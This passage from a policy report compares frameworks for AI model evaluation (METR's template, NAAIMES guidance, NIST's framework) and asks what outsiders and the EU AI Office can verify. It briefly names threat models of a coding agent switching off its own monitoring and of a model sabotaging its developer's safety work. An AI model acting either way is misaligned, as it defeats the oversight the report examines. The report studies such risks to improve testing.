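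For biological and chemical weapons, METR uses benchmarks as a stand-in for real use unless better evidence contradicts them. It notes that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took the precaution of treating a model as possibly able to help a novice. Under the template, a new model with similar benchmark scores belongs in the same tier unless, for example, a study of people in a real laboratory shows otherwise. The trial with 153 novices was such a study, but its results were too uncertain to justify moving a model out of the tier.

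This approach is a sensible way to deal with the gap between tests and actual use when a mistake could kill many people. It would be much too cautious for a tool that drafts emails. It also gives developers a reason to pay for realistic studies only when they expect favorable results.

METR's template goes further than the Code in one respect. Before releasing a model that could sabotage its developer's own safety work, the company would work with customers in areas such as critical infrastructure and the military to address the same danger there, perhaps by testing safeguards together. These customers' uses are the hardest for a developer to reconstruct by itself.

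### How other guidance compares

Voluntary guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies mentioned earlier, also recommends realistic tests. Its July 2026 *Best Practice*, written for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, recommends that a test reflect the conditions in which people will use the model "as far as is practical". For a customer-facing product, this means realistic prompts, interactions and levels of difficulty.

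The network takes three principles from NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks: external validity, comparability and cost control. These can conflict, since identical prompts make models easy to compare but may not resemble the prompts a product uses. The network handles this by scoring outputs the same way every time and choosing how far to standardize prompts and settings based on the test's purpose.

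It also distinguishes more clearly than the Code between what a model can do at its best and what it usually does. An evaluator measuring how reliable a model is in practice still has to set it up well, but must make sure the result reflects normal performance. The network warns that elicitation can also go too far, if the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until they suit only the test questions. It recommends recording every change and its effect.

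The network's guidance covers little of what the Code requires for the most serious risks. It excludes agents, safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps people. These exclusions remove most of the tests that mattered for the hypothetical coding agent in the section on the Code. An evaluator could follow the guidance fully and still learn almost nothing about whether that agent would switch off its own monitoring.

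NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is wider because it concerns whole AI systems. It recommends that organisations measure performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", document how far results generalise, and keep monitoring the system in use. This is close to the Code's idea of an expected use context, but it also includes ordinary quality, which the Code leaves out. It suits a hospital, which knows its own nurses and callers, better than a developer whose model could be used in thousands of settings. The framework is voluntary and doesn't specify how similar the conditions must be.

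### What outsiders can verify

Anyone who can use a public model can rerun a public benchmark on it. Suppose a developer reports a score of 80% on 500 questions and an outsider gets 72% with the same settings. Chance alone would rarely make two such runs differ by more than about 5 points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500)), so something else probably differs. The outsider can't tell whether the difference is in the model, a safeguard or an instruction that the developer didn't mention. If the scores agree, the outsider has confirmed that one result but learned nothing about the developer's tests on biological weapons or long coding sessions.

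Outsiders generally can't test a version of the model without safeguards, read the full Model Report or see what share of customers let an agent work unsupervised. Without knowing that share, they can't judge whether a developer chose representative uses to test, even if it publishes every test in full. Government bodies such as AISI sometimes get a version without safeguards, but they need the developer's cooperation, and their results cover only the risks they examine.

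Paid external evaluators may get better access, but they depend on the developer for it and often for their income. The AI Office is working on a way to score their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. This standard is difficult to meet in a young field with few possible customers, because an evaluator that earns half its income from one developer has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

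In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Meta agreed to this after refusing to sign the EU Code. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards are ready. An auditor might also confirm that a company followed its own testing procedure without checking whether the tests resemble real use.

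The AI Office is in the best position to check, because it receives the Model Reports, can demand more information and can evaluate a model itself. In November, three civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter that this is not yet enough. According to Uuk, they wrote that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. To verify claims about expected uses, the EU would need to compare a company's list of tests with records of what its customers do, then repeat some of the tests with the same tools.
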